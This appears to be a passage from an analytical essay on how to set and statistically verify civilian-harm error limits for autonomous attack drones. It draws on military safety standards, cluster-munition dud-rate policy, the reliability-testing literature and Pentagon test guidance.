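The human error rate also depends on how well a force supports its people. In early 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders about cutting a programme that helped them avoid civilian casualties. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program* (2026) reports that Central Command warned the cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification", but Hegseth went ahead. An American air campaign in Yemen that spring killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes. Those deaths don't prove that the cuts caused any particular mistake. But if Central Command was right, such cuts could make human performance worse and so lower the standard a drone has to meet to match it.

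A fair baseline would come from showing trained operators and the software the same objects, through the same sensor, with the same time to decide. Matching the operators' error rate per object might still not be enough. If operators accepted 1 per cent of false targets, a drone with the same error rate would have a 39 per cent chance of making at least one wrong attack over 50 false targets. Operators who are in contact may have a colleague, a commander or a second look to correct their errors.

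### Military safety categories

Engineers already rate the risk of accidents with military equipment by combining each accident's severity with its probability, using the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). The standard classes any accident that could kill someone as catastrophic. An appendix gives example probabilities: "probable" runs from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10, "occasional" from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, "remote" from 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000, and "improbable" is below 1 in a million.

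The standard covers unintentional death, injury and damage. An attack on a bus that the software misclassified as a launcher could reasonably count as unintentional, since nobody meant to kill the passengers. But the weapon would have worked as designed, and the standard gives no guidance on whether a mistaken choice of target is an accident under its definition.

The result also depends on whether the probability is given per missile firing, per flight hour, over the life of one item or in some other unit. For example, a drone might have a 1 per cent probability of error per mission and meet 50 false targets in ten hours, in a scenario where each wrong attack would kill someone.

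| Unit of exposure | Chance of a wrong attack | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 missions | Almost certain | Frequent | High |
| One mission | 1% | Probable | High |
| One flight hour | 0.1% | Occasional | High |
| One false target | 0.02% | Remote | Serious |

Every row describes the same drone, but its risk level falls from high to serious when the unit is a single encounter. Anyone who uses these categories therefore has to choose the unit before seeing the results. A mission or a campaign is a better unit here because people on the ground are exposed to the whole search, not just one classification.

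A program can proceed even with a serious or high risk, once the proper authority accepts the risk and a representative of the users agrees. For a weapon in operational use, that representative is a command or agency formally designated for the role. This makes sense for an aircraft with a faulty ejector seat, because the crew are among the users represented. Civilians beneath an armed drone have no comparable representative, so the method is useful for recording the risk to them but a poor way of deciding how much they should bear.

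### The 1 per cent limit on unexploded submunitions

The United States has previously set a numerical reliability limit to protect civilians. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, called submunitions, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that cluster munitions used after 2018 must leave less than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, with no waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019).

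In November 2017, a little over a year before the limit was due to take effect, the Pentagon reversed the policy. In extreme situations, commanders may now use munitions that exceed the 1 per cent limit, and there is no deadline for replacing them. New purchases must still meet the limit or have advanced features that reduce the danger from unexploded submunitions. The 2017 policy was still the most recent in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026).

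A legal limit on failure rates was flexible too. A 2009 US law banned exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent, but the President could waive it, according to a Reuters report relayed by the blog WNU Editor (2023). In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions for which the Pentagon claimed a rate below 2.35 per cent, as Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%* reported while the decision was pending. The Pentagon official Colin Kahl defended the transfer by arguing that a Russian victory would be worse for Ukraine's civilians.

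Measuring failure rates caused as much trouble as setting policy. Some manufacturers claimed that 2 to 5 per cent of submunitions failed to explode, while clearance specialists frequently reported 10 to 30 per cent. Soft ground, trees, temperature and the age of the munition affect the failure rate. NATO dropped about 295,000 submunitions over Kosovo and Yugoslavia in 1999. A 1 per cent failure rate would have left about 2,950 unexploded, while rates of 10 to 30 per cent would have left about 29,500 to 88,500.

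The disagreement continues over the XM1208, a new artillery shell that carries nine submunitions. Responsible Statecraft reports that contractors put its failure rate below 1 per cent in testing conditions and that weapons analysts doubt the claim. Members of Congress Jacobs and Houlahan (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask for details of the purchase, made under a contract worth up to $829.1 million.

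The 1 per cent figure for submunitions that fail to explode should not carry over to drones, because it concerns mechanical failures rather than recognition errors. Its history is still useful because it shows two ways a numerical limit can fail. A government can drop or waive the limit when it wants the weapon badly enough, and a weapon can meet the limit in tests but not in the field.

### Should the law or policy set a number at all?

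Supporters of the "as good as a human" standard point out that the alternative to a drone is usually another way of attacking, which has errors of its own. If a drone would kill fewer civilians than the pilots or artillery crews it replaces, waiting until it is nearly perfect would mean more civilian deaths. The law doesn't expect perfection from commanders either. But nobody has published the human error rate per encounter, so a maker's claim to have beaten it would be hard to disprove. Even if drones and humans had the same average error rate, the harm could still differ. Different operators make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a recogniser may attack the same kind of bus, and a drone that is out of contact can't receive word that the first attack was wrong.

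Those differences are the main argument for holding drones to a stricter standard than people. Another is that if cheap drones allow an armed force to fly ten times as many missions, the same error rate per mission leads to ten times as many wrong attacks. The best counterargument is that a standard too strict for any useful drone to meet may push armed forces towards something worse. American officials made a similar argument about cluster munitions when they predicted that a ban would lead to more massed artillery and rocket fire. This is a real possibility, but anyone who makes the argument has to show that it holds for each mission, because a drone may also make attacks possible that nobody would otherwise have carried out. An extremely low error rate may also be impossible to prove with a practical number of tests.

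Others would refuse to set any number. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, and a force could treat a published limit of one dead family in so many missions as an allowance. The law also applies to each attack, not to the average over many decisions that a rate describes. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that a correct identification is not good enough if it is correct by luck. In its example, a drone normally relies on its own recogniser, a human operator and separate surveillance. If the drone loses communications, what its own camera shows may no longer justify an attack, and it may have to withdraw, however accurate it has been in the past.

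This is a good argument against treating a numerical error limit as sufficient, but a weaker one against having a limit at all, because the recogniser needs a threshold before the drone can attack anything. If the law and public policy don't limit the resulting error rate, a designer or mission planner will choose it, probably in private and possibly with only military success in mind. A government could avoid both problems by setting a maximum error rate in addition to the existing legal duties. A drone would have to stay within that maximum to fly the mission, and would still need a lawful reason for every attack.

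## How many tests would prove it?

A limit on the false acceptance probability is useful only if testers can check whether a drone meets it. A limit of 0.02 per cent per false target keeps the mission error probability at 1 per cent over 50 encounters. To show at 95 per cent confidence that a recogniser meets this limit, testers would need about 15,000 independent encounters with false targets without a single false acceptance.

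### What a run without errors shows

Suppose testers show a recogniser n false targets and it rejects them all. If its errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^n, where q is the false acceptance probability. A recogniser that accepts 1 per cent of false targets would get through 100 encounters without an error 37 per cent of the time, so 100 clean encounters are weak evidence that q is below 1 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence, testers have to continue until a recogniser exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

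(1 − q)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − q) is about −q when q is small, n is roughly 3/q. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, n clean encounters support the claim that q is below about 3/n.

If the recogniser makes one error, testers can use the exact binomial formula for the chance of one error or none:

(1 − q)^n + nq(1 − q)^(n−1) = 0.05

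The table gives the number of encounters needed for 95 per cent confidence.

| Claimed limit on q | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.02% | about 15,000 | about 23,700 | about 31,500 |

One error makes the test almost 60 per cent longer. If testers record one error and still stop at 299 encounters, they can claim only that q is below about 1.6 per cent.

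The test also fails many good recognisers. One with half the permitted error rate has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 15,000 encounters without an error, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about a quarter of the time.

Only encounters with false targets count towards these totals, so test records must separate false acceptances from misses. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records showing only that a failure occurred, and not which kind, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when used cautiously.

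Separate limits also need separate tests. In the earlier example with 40 civilian vehicles and ten decoys, the limits were 0.025 per cent for civilian vehicles and 2.2 per cent for decoys. Testers would need about 12,000 error-free encounters with civilian vehicles but only 135 with decoys.

### Why 15,000 images are not 15,000 trials

A test team can collect 15,000 images in a few days by filming 100 scenes from 150 viewpoints each. But if the software correctly rejects a lorry beside a barn, it will probably reject the same lorry from a slightly different angle, so the second image adds little evidence.

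The within-scene correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results from one scene are. At 0, a new view of the same lorry is worth as much as a new lorry in a new place, and at 1 it is worth nothing. With m views per scene, the images are worth roughly this many independent trials:

effective number = total images / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 149 × 0.2, or 30.8, and the 15,000 images are equivalent to about 487 independent ones. A run without errors then shows only that q is likely to be below about 0.6 per cent. Over a mission with 50 false targets, the mission error probability could be as high as about 27 per cent. A maker who treated the images as independent would claim an upper limit of 1 per cent from the same data.

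Ten times as many views of the same scenes would raise the effective number of trials only from 487 to 499, and no number of views could raise it above 500. At 150 views per scene, the team would need about 3,080 scenes to match 15,000 independent trials.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that a run without errors cannot confirm, because testers can see whether errors cluster only when errors occur. The bound on q would be 0.17 per cent at a correlation of 0.05 and 1.5 per cent at 0.5. Testers could estimate the correlation from earlier tests in which the recogniser made errors, provided the software and scenes were similar. Different scenes can also share a decoy model, a season or a region, which further reduces the effective number of tests.

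Research on self-driving cars faces the same difficulty. Salako and Muhammad count each software decision, rather than each sensor sample, as one trial, and still call independence "only approximate, at best". Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a series of mistakes in a row. They also found that in some situations a test without failures justifies less confidence than a test with a few. One plausible reason is that a test without failures may have covered only easy conditions, while scattered failures suggest that the test included some hard ones.

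### What aircraft and car engineers concluded

The best-known arguments about the limits of testing come from civil engineering projects with much stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that may fail in no more than one in a billion 10-hour missions. They calculated that it would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years to see a failure.

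The drone test is still possible, because a limit of 0.02 per cent per encounter is far looser. Drones also make relevant decisions much less often. The drone in the running example meets five false targets an hour, while flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli showed that slow systems are much easier to test if a computer can run through the inputs quickly. At a tenth of a second per recorded encounter, 15,000 encounters would take 25 minutes.

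Collecting those encounters is the most expensive part of the test, because at five an hour they would take 3,000 flight hours, and somebody would have to establish what each object really was. Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether the software's answers are correct often takes longer than producing them.

They also warn that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers have to examine each stage separately. This applies to a drone that searches from afternoon into night. Showing a failure rate of no more than 0.02 per cent in each of ten combinations of light, weather and terrain would take about 150,000 encounters in total without a failure, or 30,000 flight hours.

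A stricter requirement would take too long to prove by testing, as with aircraft. Limiting the chance of one or more wrong attacks to 1 per cent over a thousand missions allows only one false acceptance in five million encounters. Showing that would take about 15 million encounters without a false acceptance, or 3 million flight hours.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, the same 100 cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.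 Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

Those who replied later changed the question more than the mathematics. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop noted that, according to RAND's graph, a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and just as often. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculated that validating a target for fatal crashes would take only millions of miles in California, the United States and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where human drivers already have few fatal crashes.

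Just as car tests can count crashes instead of deaths, drone tests could count civilian vehicles whose scores came close to the attack threshold. That would produce evidence faster, but it would help only if these near misses reliably predicted wrong attacks. A recogniser that wrongly gives one kind of bus a very high score might produce few near misses before attacking one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe after a period of perfect operation. An assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of a further t hours without failure at:

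t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore only 50 per cent. By the same reasoning, after about 4,950 encounters without an error, the chance of getting through 50 more without one is 99 per cent. That takes far fewer encounters than 15,000 because the 99 per cent figure averages over all the error rates the recogniser might have. After those 4,950 encounters, the assessor would be only 63 per cent sure that q was below 0.02 per cent. A government would have to decide whether it wanted a given chance of getting through the next 50 encounters or a given level of confidence that q was below 0.02 per cent.

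In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the reliability that can feasibly be claimed depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for. They reject some readers' interpretation of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show.

### Stopping the test early

In a sequential test, testers look at the results after every encounter and stop once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the recogniser. The standard version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible error rates. Suppose testers want to distinguish a good recogniser, with q at 0.002 per cent, from an unacceptable one, with q at 0.02 per cent, and will tolerate about a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a good one and the same chance of accepting an unacceptable one. They accept the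 recogniser once the results are 19 times more likely at the good rate than at the unacceptable rate, and reject it once the results are 19 times more likely at the unacceptable rate.

Sequential testing saves time mainly on bad recognisers. The test rejects a recogniser that makes two errors within the first 9,200 encounters. One that accepts 1 per cent of false targets would make its second error, and fail, after about 200 encounters on average. Acceptance still takes at least 16,400 encounters without an error, slightly more than the fixed test. Each error adds about 12,800 encounters to that requirement, so a good recogniser can still pass after one unlucky result.

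The method assumes that the error rate stays constant and that testers choose the stopping rule in advance. Suppose they plan a test of 15,000 encounters without errors, then extend it to 23,700 when one error appears. A recogniser whose error rate is exactly at the limit would pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. If they restart the count after every error, that recogniser is certain to pass eventually, after about 95,000 encounters on average.

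### Counting what testers already know

A Bayesian method starts with an assessor's prior confidence in the system and updates it with the test results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that this is more realistic than RAND's approach, because assessors already have evidence from design checks and simulation before a car is tested on the road. But assessors have to describe their beliefs in more detail than they can justify, and when failures are rare those details can determine the result.

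Their conservative version asks for less. An assessor might state only a confidence θ that q is no higher than an ambitious goal, g. The method then chooses the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. For a clean test, it places all the remaining probability just above the required limit, L, which gives:

confidence = θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

With g at 0.002 per cent and L at 0.02 per cent, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the recogniser is good needs about 4,200 clean encounters to reach 95 per cent. Starting at 80 per cent takes about 8,700. Starting at 50 per cent takes 16,400, so a neutral assessor needs no fewer encounters than the ordinary test requires. An assessor who starts at 10 per cent would be only 62 per cent confident after 15,000 clean encounters. The ordinary test gives "95 per cent confidence" in all four cases, because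 that figure measures how hard the test was to pass, not how likely the recogniser is to be good.

The main question is whether anyone can justify starting at 90 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose previous n products had all met their requirements. Without other knowledge, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90 per cent after eight successes. A drone maker would therefore need eight similar recognisers that had all met the 0.002 per cent goal, and showing that even one had met it would take about 150,000 error-free encounters.

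Zhao and colleagues have a better source of prior confidence for cars. A car can carry a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings it to a stop, and engineers can verify that subsystem by conventional methods. A drone could carry a similar device that blocks attacks outside an approved area, but it would not protect a bus inside the area. Testing may not make up for weak prior confidence. Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor starts with too little confidence and doubts that the tests are independent, favourable results eventually lower that confidence.

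Evidence about cars can also build up in use. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small fleet operates first and its safe operation justifies a larger one. The method depends on learning what happened on each trip. A drone that is out of contact and destroys itself when it strikes may leave no record of what it hit.

### Replacing real encounters with simulated ones

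Simulation could supply 15,000 different scenes cheaply, but they would be a valid test only if the recogniser made the same errors on them as on real scenes. In *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory presentation, Gray (2023) calls the mismatch between synthetic and real sensor data a significant problem for the Pentagon. Recognisers trained on synthetic data perform worse on real data. Developers may lack accurate models of enemy equipment or of how its materials look to an infrared or radar sensor. These gaps would also make a simulated test unreliable.

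A larger simulation does not correct this. Suppose the simulator leaves out a type of farm vehicle that makes up one in every thousand false targets in the real search area, and the recogniser accepts half of them. Those vehicles alone add 0.05 percentage points to q, two and a half times the limit, but a million simulated encounters would not reveal the problem. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts then shifted to whether the test equipment and the method for judging each answer could be trusted. Simulated encounters should count towards the 15,000 only as far as comparisons with real flights support them.

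### Testing mainly the hard cases

Most false targets are easy to reject, so testers could spend their time on the few that closely resemble real targets. Suppose these hard cases make up 1 per cent of encounters and the recogniser makes no errors on the rest. To keep q below 0.02 per cent overall, the recogniser must accept fewer than 2 per cent of the hard cases, and 149 error-free encounters with them would show that, making the test a hundred times shorter.

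That saving depends on both assumptions. If a drone searches near a depot full of similar lorries and hard cases make up 10 per cent of encounters, the same result supports a limit of only 0.2 per cent. If the recogniser accepts one in a thousand of the supposedly easy objects, q is already about five times too high.

People may also be poor at predicting which cases software will get wrong. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually fails on specific and non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too great. A tester who chose hard cases by vehicle shape, for example, would have missed that the radar networks relied on the surrounding ground to identify vehicles. Hard-case tests are good for finding faults, and a few hundred encounters could be enough to reject a bad recogniser. To approve a recogniser, testers would also need a large random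 sample of ordinary objects.

### What retraining and new decoys do to the evidence

Retraining a recogniser changes the numbers inside the network that determine all its decisions, so a version that learns to reject a new decoy may start accepting a type of van that the old version rejected. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair to ordinary software can also introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system, and that only a long run without failures builds confidence that the repair has not made it worse.

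A small change in average accuracy reveals little about this. Gray asks whether 89.7 per cent is statistically different from 89.5 per cent. If developers tested the old and new versions on separate sets of images, they would need about 180,000 independent images in each set to detect a difference that small at the usual 5 per cent level. The new version could also score higher on average while making more errors on buses.

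Extrapolating from a record of steady improvement is not a sound substitute for testing. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times, so each gain in reliability took proportionally more testing. Zhao and colleagues likewise reject the trend in how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars as a basis for safety claims. They treat thorough retraining of a component as a change in the failure rate, and they count earlier evidence only when there is a stated and justified belief about how the old and new rates are related.

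An update may not require another 3,000 flight hours. If testers kept recordings of the original 15,000 encounters, they could run the new version on all of them in less than an hour. This works if the developers have never seen the recordings. Once they have studied the errors and trained on those scenes, the software may get a perfect score only because it has learned the test. Even if the recordings stay secret, a developer who submits many versions and keeps whichever passes is partly selecting for luck. Recordings also fix the drone's path, but a new version might turn towards an object the old one ignored and see it from an angle nobody recorded.

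An enemy can make the evidence obsolete by introducing a new type of decoy, even if the software doesn't change. The false acceptance probability is an average over the types of false target in the area, as in Jacques's example, so adding a type can change it. Suppose a recogniser meets the 0.02 per cent limit on every existing type but accepts the new decoy half the time. If that decoy makes up 2 per cent of the objects the drone meets, the average rises to about 1 per cent, and the mission error probability over 50 encounters rises from 1 to 40 per cent.

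The evidence about civilian vehicles still holds after the new decoy appears, as long as the software and the traffic stay the same. If testers can capture or copy the decoy, they need only 135 encounters without an error to show that the recogniser meets the looser 2.2 per cent limit. But if the recogniser fails and the developers retrain it, they also have to repeat the test on 12,000 civilian vehicles. An enemy who can build new decoys faster than testers can complete that work could prevent testing from ever catching up, or push the drone's users into flying a version that nobody has fully tested.

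## What should a realistic test contain?

In a realistic test, the drone flies for as long as a real mission, with its link cut, over ground that contains civilian traffic, friendly vehicles and unfamiliar decoys. Some flights include no real target. Such flights are slow and expensive, so testers need cheaper stages first to find obvious faults and decide what is worth testing in flight.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends building up in stages like this because no single method can produce enough evidence about an autonomous system. Methods that cover huge numbers of situations have to simplify them, and the most accurate tests can cover only a few.

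### Defining what the test must cover

Testers begin by defining the operating envelope, which is the range of places, times, weather, target types and mission lengths they will test and the armed force may then approve. If they test the drone over summer farmland for up to four hours, they learn little about a ten-hour flight over a snow-covered town. A wider envelope makes the drone more useful, but the number of conditions to test grows quickly. Three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, day and night, and the start and end of the flight already make 36 combinations.

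In the US Air Force handbook *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, Livermore and Leonard (2020) suggest reducing that number by running a few tests in many conditions, dropping the conditions that make little difference and concentrating on the rest. This can miss rare errors. If fog raised the false acceptance probability from 0.02 to 0.2 per cent, testers would still have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no false acceptances in 50 encounters in fog. They might notice the problem sooner by checking whether fog moves the confidence scores of false targets closer to the attack threshold.

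Testers also need a list of objects that includes each target type in different states, several kinds of decoy, friendly vehicles, and the civilian vehicles common in the area, especially those about the size of a target. They should write down the correct decision for each object before the test. Otherwise, someone could decide afterwards that an attack on a burnt-out tank or an abandoned army lorry had been correct.

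### Recordings that the developer has never seen

The cheapest test is to run the recogniser on recorded sensor data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to keep an independent dataset that they never share with the developers. This dataset must represent operating conditions, share no examples with the training data, and include unfamiliar examples.

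Banning shared examples between the training and test sets may not be enough. Two photographs of the same lorry in the same field are different examples, but a network can learn to recognise the field, as Shaya's radar tests showed. Testers should therefore withhold all examples of certain vehicles, places and dates from training.

Testers should also use the version of the software that will fly. Developers may compress a network to fit a small onboard computer, and the manual requires testers to consider how compression affects the network. The guidebook recommends running the software on its actual processor to check that decisions arrive in time.

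Tests on recordings can measure, across thousands of known objects, how often the recogniser accepts them, but not whether the drone would have found its way to those objects or what it would have done next.

### Simulation, and how flights check it

Livermore and Leonard expect testers to run most test points in simulation and fly only the most important ones. Simulation is particularly good for finding flaws in a drone's decision rules. In *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Cheney and King (2020) simulated drones searching an area that contained true and false targets. In one run with three drones, the rule for dividing the work gave too much weight to distance, so a drone could break off its search to confirm a target it had just found itself. That would defeat the purpose of having another drone check the target, and simulation exposed the flaw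 without using any aircraft or range time.

Cheney and King set the sensor's error rates themselves, so their simulation could show how recognition errors affect a search but not how often a real sensor would make them.

A more elaborate simulator generates images and runs the recogniser on them, so the errors come from the recogniser itself. The guidebook calls the difference between simulated and real conditions the "reality gap". It also notes that some decision software works properly only in real time, so running a simulation faster can make it less realistic. With such software, a ten-hour mission would take ten hours to simulate, although testers could run many copies at once.

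Pentagon policy requires officials to validate a simulation for a specific intended use. To use one to test whether a drone can tell a target from a decoy, testers have to show that the simulation predicts false acceptances. The tests that Ratches described showed that predicting detections correctly is not enough.

Testers could check the simulator fairly by recording its predictions, then flying the recogniser over the same types of object and comparing the results. Suppose the simulator predicts a false acceptance probability of 0.02 per cent, and 1,000 real encounters produce no errors. That result would occur 82 per cent of the time if the prediction were right, but also 37 per cent of the time if the true figure were five times higher. The flights would therefore only weakly support the simulator.

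Testers can also check the simulator against the same flights by recalculating the results at a looser threshold. If the simulator predicts that the recogniser will accept 5 per cent of false targets at that threshold, 1,000 encounters with them should produce about 50 acceptances, usually between 36 and 64. A count of 90 would show that the simulator was wrong, while 52 would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that it predicts the rarest errors correctly. If developers then adjust the simulator to match the flights, testers need new flights to check it again.

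### Captive-carry flights

In a captive-carry test, an aircraft carries the seeker (the drone's sensor and recognition software), which searches and records its decisions but cannot attack. Testers can therefore fly it over ordinary roads and farms, where it observes real traffic instead of the same few vehicles on a test range. This makes captive-carry flights the best source of the thousands of civilian encounters that a strict limit requires. Testers could take sharper photographs from a second aircraft to establish what each object was.

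Another aircraft can stand in for the drone. Livermore and Leonard describe how the Air Force's test pilot school has used a crewed Learjet and a modified F-16 as stand-ins for uncrewed aircraft, with a safety system that stops the software from putting the aircraft out of control. A stand-in reduces the risk and lets testing start earlier, but it may fly at a different height and speed from the drone, or vibrate differently.

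Captive-carry tests also end before the drone would finish classifying the object. At closer range, it might detect that a tank was inflatable, or it might misclassify the tank as real with more confidence. Testers can partly address this by flying the drone itself without a warhead and letting it approach an object before breaking off.

The handbook also describes feeding simulated objects to the software while a real aircraft is in flight. In its example, an aircraft avoids a collision with another aircraft that exists only in a computer, and engineers test the sensors separately. This works well for collision avoidance, but it doesn't test how a physical object looks to a physical sensor, which matters most with a decoy.

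### Full-length missions with the link cut

Testers then fly the unarmed drone on complete missions and cut the link without warning. Range staff still need a way to stop the drone, but they can use a separate safety receiver that passes no information to the mission software. The drone has to handle navigation drift, changing light, equipment faults and recognition errors together. Testing the parts separately cannot replace full missions, because parts that work well alone can fail in combination, as the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook.

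Testers need to measure recognition at the end of the flight as well as the start. Suppose the drone has a 0.1 per cent chance of accepting each of the first 45 false targets it meets and a 2 per cent chance of accepting each of the last five. The chance that it accepts at least one during the mission is about 14 per cent, but testers who looked only at the early encounters would estimate 5 per cent. A simple test is to send the drone past the same objects soon after launch and again just before landing. If the second pass is at night, testers also need to send a freshly launched drone past the objects at night to separate the effect of darkness from that of ten hours in the air.

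Livermore and Leonard favour many short test events because developers get results sooner. This is good advice for finding faults during development, but ten one-hour flights can't reveal a fault that appears only in the ninth hour of continuous flight.

Some missions should contain no valid target. If every test includes a real tank, a drone that attacks whatever looks most like a tank may get a perfect score. On a range with only tractors and decoys, the same drone would attack one of them. Neither the developers nor the people preparing the drone should know which missions have no target.

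Full-length missions also have a statistical advantage because each counts as one trial, so testers don't have to assume that the errors within it are independent. But few armed forces will fly enough of them. Fifty ten-hour missions take 500 flight hours. Even if none includes a wrong decision to attack, they show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the probability of such an error in a mission is below about 5.8 per cent.

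The test should end with a small number of live attacks, which can show that the drone stays on the chosen object during its final approach and that the warhead works. These attacks are too few to give much information about error rates, since ten successes in ten attacks are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent.

### Decoys from an independent team

Developers have a reason to choose decoys that their software can reject, and success against such decoys proves little, as the American missile defence tests showed. A separate team, whose pay does not depend on whether the drone passes, should therefore build the decoys. After each round, the team should study which decoys fooled the drone and improve the designs, as an enemy would.

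Existing rules provide some basis for including decoys in tests. The Department of Defense's manual requires live-fire testing to include "evasion", which it defines broadly enough to cover any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system into producing inaccurate results. A decoy fits that definition. The guidebook also lists adversarial testing as a method.

The software must stay the same during each round. If developers retrain it between rounds, testers should report the new version's results separately and check that it hasn't got worse at rejecting civilian vehicles. They should also report the latest round on its own. If the drone accepts 2 per cent of decoys in the first round and 40 per cent in the third, an average would hide how quickly the team learned to fool it.

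A team with enough time and money will probably fool any recogniser eventually, so the test should give the team a budget and deadline similar to what a real opponent could manage, and the report should state both. Even then, the result measures how hard the drone is to fool. It does not predict how many decoys the drone will attack in a war, because that also depends on how many the enemy builds and where it puts them.

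### Recording the basis for each decision

A drone can reject a decoy for a bad reason, such as the unusually short grass under it. The result looks like a success, but it won't carry over to another field. For every encounter, the drone should record the sensor data, the scores for all classes, the threshold, its estimated position, the state of its sensors, the software version and any rule that made it abstain.

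Livermore and Leonard recommend detailed logs from each part of the software, so that analysts can work out why the system acted as it did. For example, they could tell whether a mistake during a search came from identifying an object or from tracking it. The guidebook advises designing the system from the start so that testers can see these internal processes.

Such logs show a neural network's inputs and outputs, but not which feature determined the output. Testers can investigate further by removing the vehicle from the recorded images, as Shaya did, but only if they recover the data. This is another reason to do most of the testing with drones that do not destroy themselves.

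### The figures a test report should give

A useful report would break down the results by object type and condition. The figures in this example are invented, and the upper limits assume independent encounters and 95 per cent confidence.

| Object | Stage | Encounters | Declared a target | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | First hour | 100 | 85 | 5 | Detection probability about 85% |
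| Real targets | Tenth hour | 100 | 55 | 35 | Detection probability about 55% |
| Civilian vehicles | First hour | 3,000 | 0 | 30 | False acceptance probability below 0.10% |
| Civilian vehicles | Tenth hour | 300 | 0 | 60 | False acceptance probability below 1.0% |
| Decoys | Round one | 150 | 3 | 5 | False acceptance probability below 5.1% |
| Decoys | Round three | 150 | 60 | 8 | False acceptance probability below 47% |

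A maker could truthfully report a false acceptance rate of 1.8 per cent for this test, since the drone accepted 63 of 3,600 false targets. That would hide the drone's poor performance against improved decoys. If the maker also left out the abstentions, the drone would appear to detect 85 per cent of real targets in the tenth hour (55 of 65), although it attacked only 55 of the 100 it met.

The report also needs an estimate of the mission error probability, with its interval and the number of false targets it assumes. On a mission with 40 civilian vehicles, the chance of attacking at least one could be as high as 3.9 per cent based on the first-hour results, or 33 per cent based on the tenth-hour results alone. The drone attacked no civilian vehicles in either stage, so the difference comes entirely from the smaller number of late encounters. If the mission also included ten decoys, the chance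 of attacking at least one decoy would be about 18 per cent at the rate measured in round one and 99 per cent at the rate in round three.

The test report should give calibration separately for each object type and condition. It should also count flights that testers aborted, because leaving them out could remove the missions in which something went wrong.

Publishing all of this would tell an enemy which decoys to build. A government could reasonably give the full decoy results only to independent reviewers with security clearance. Error rates for civilian vehicles are much less useful to an enemy, so the case for publishing them is stronger.

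### How existing guidance compares

According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, Pentagon manuals set out what testing must include, and guidebooks explain how to carry it out. The guidebook on autonomous systems has a companion for their AI components, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

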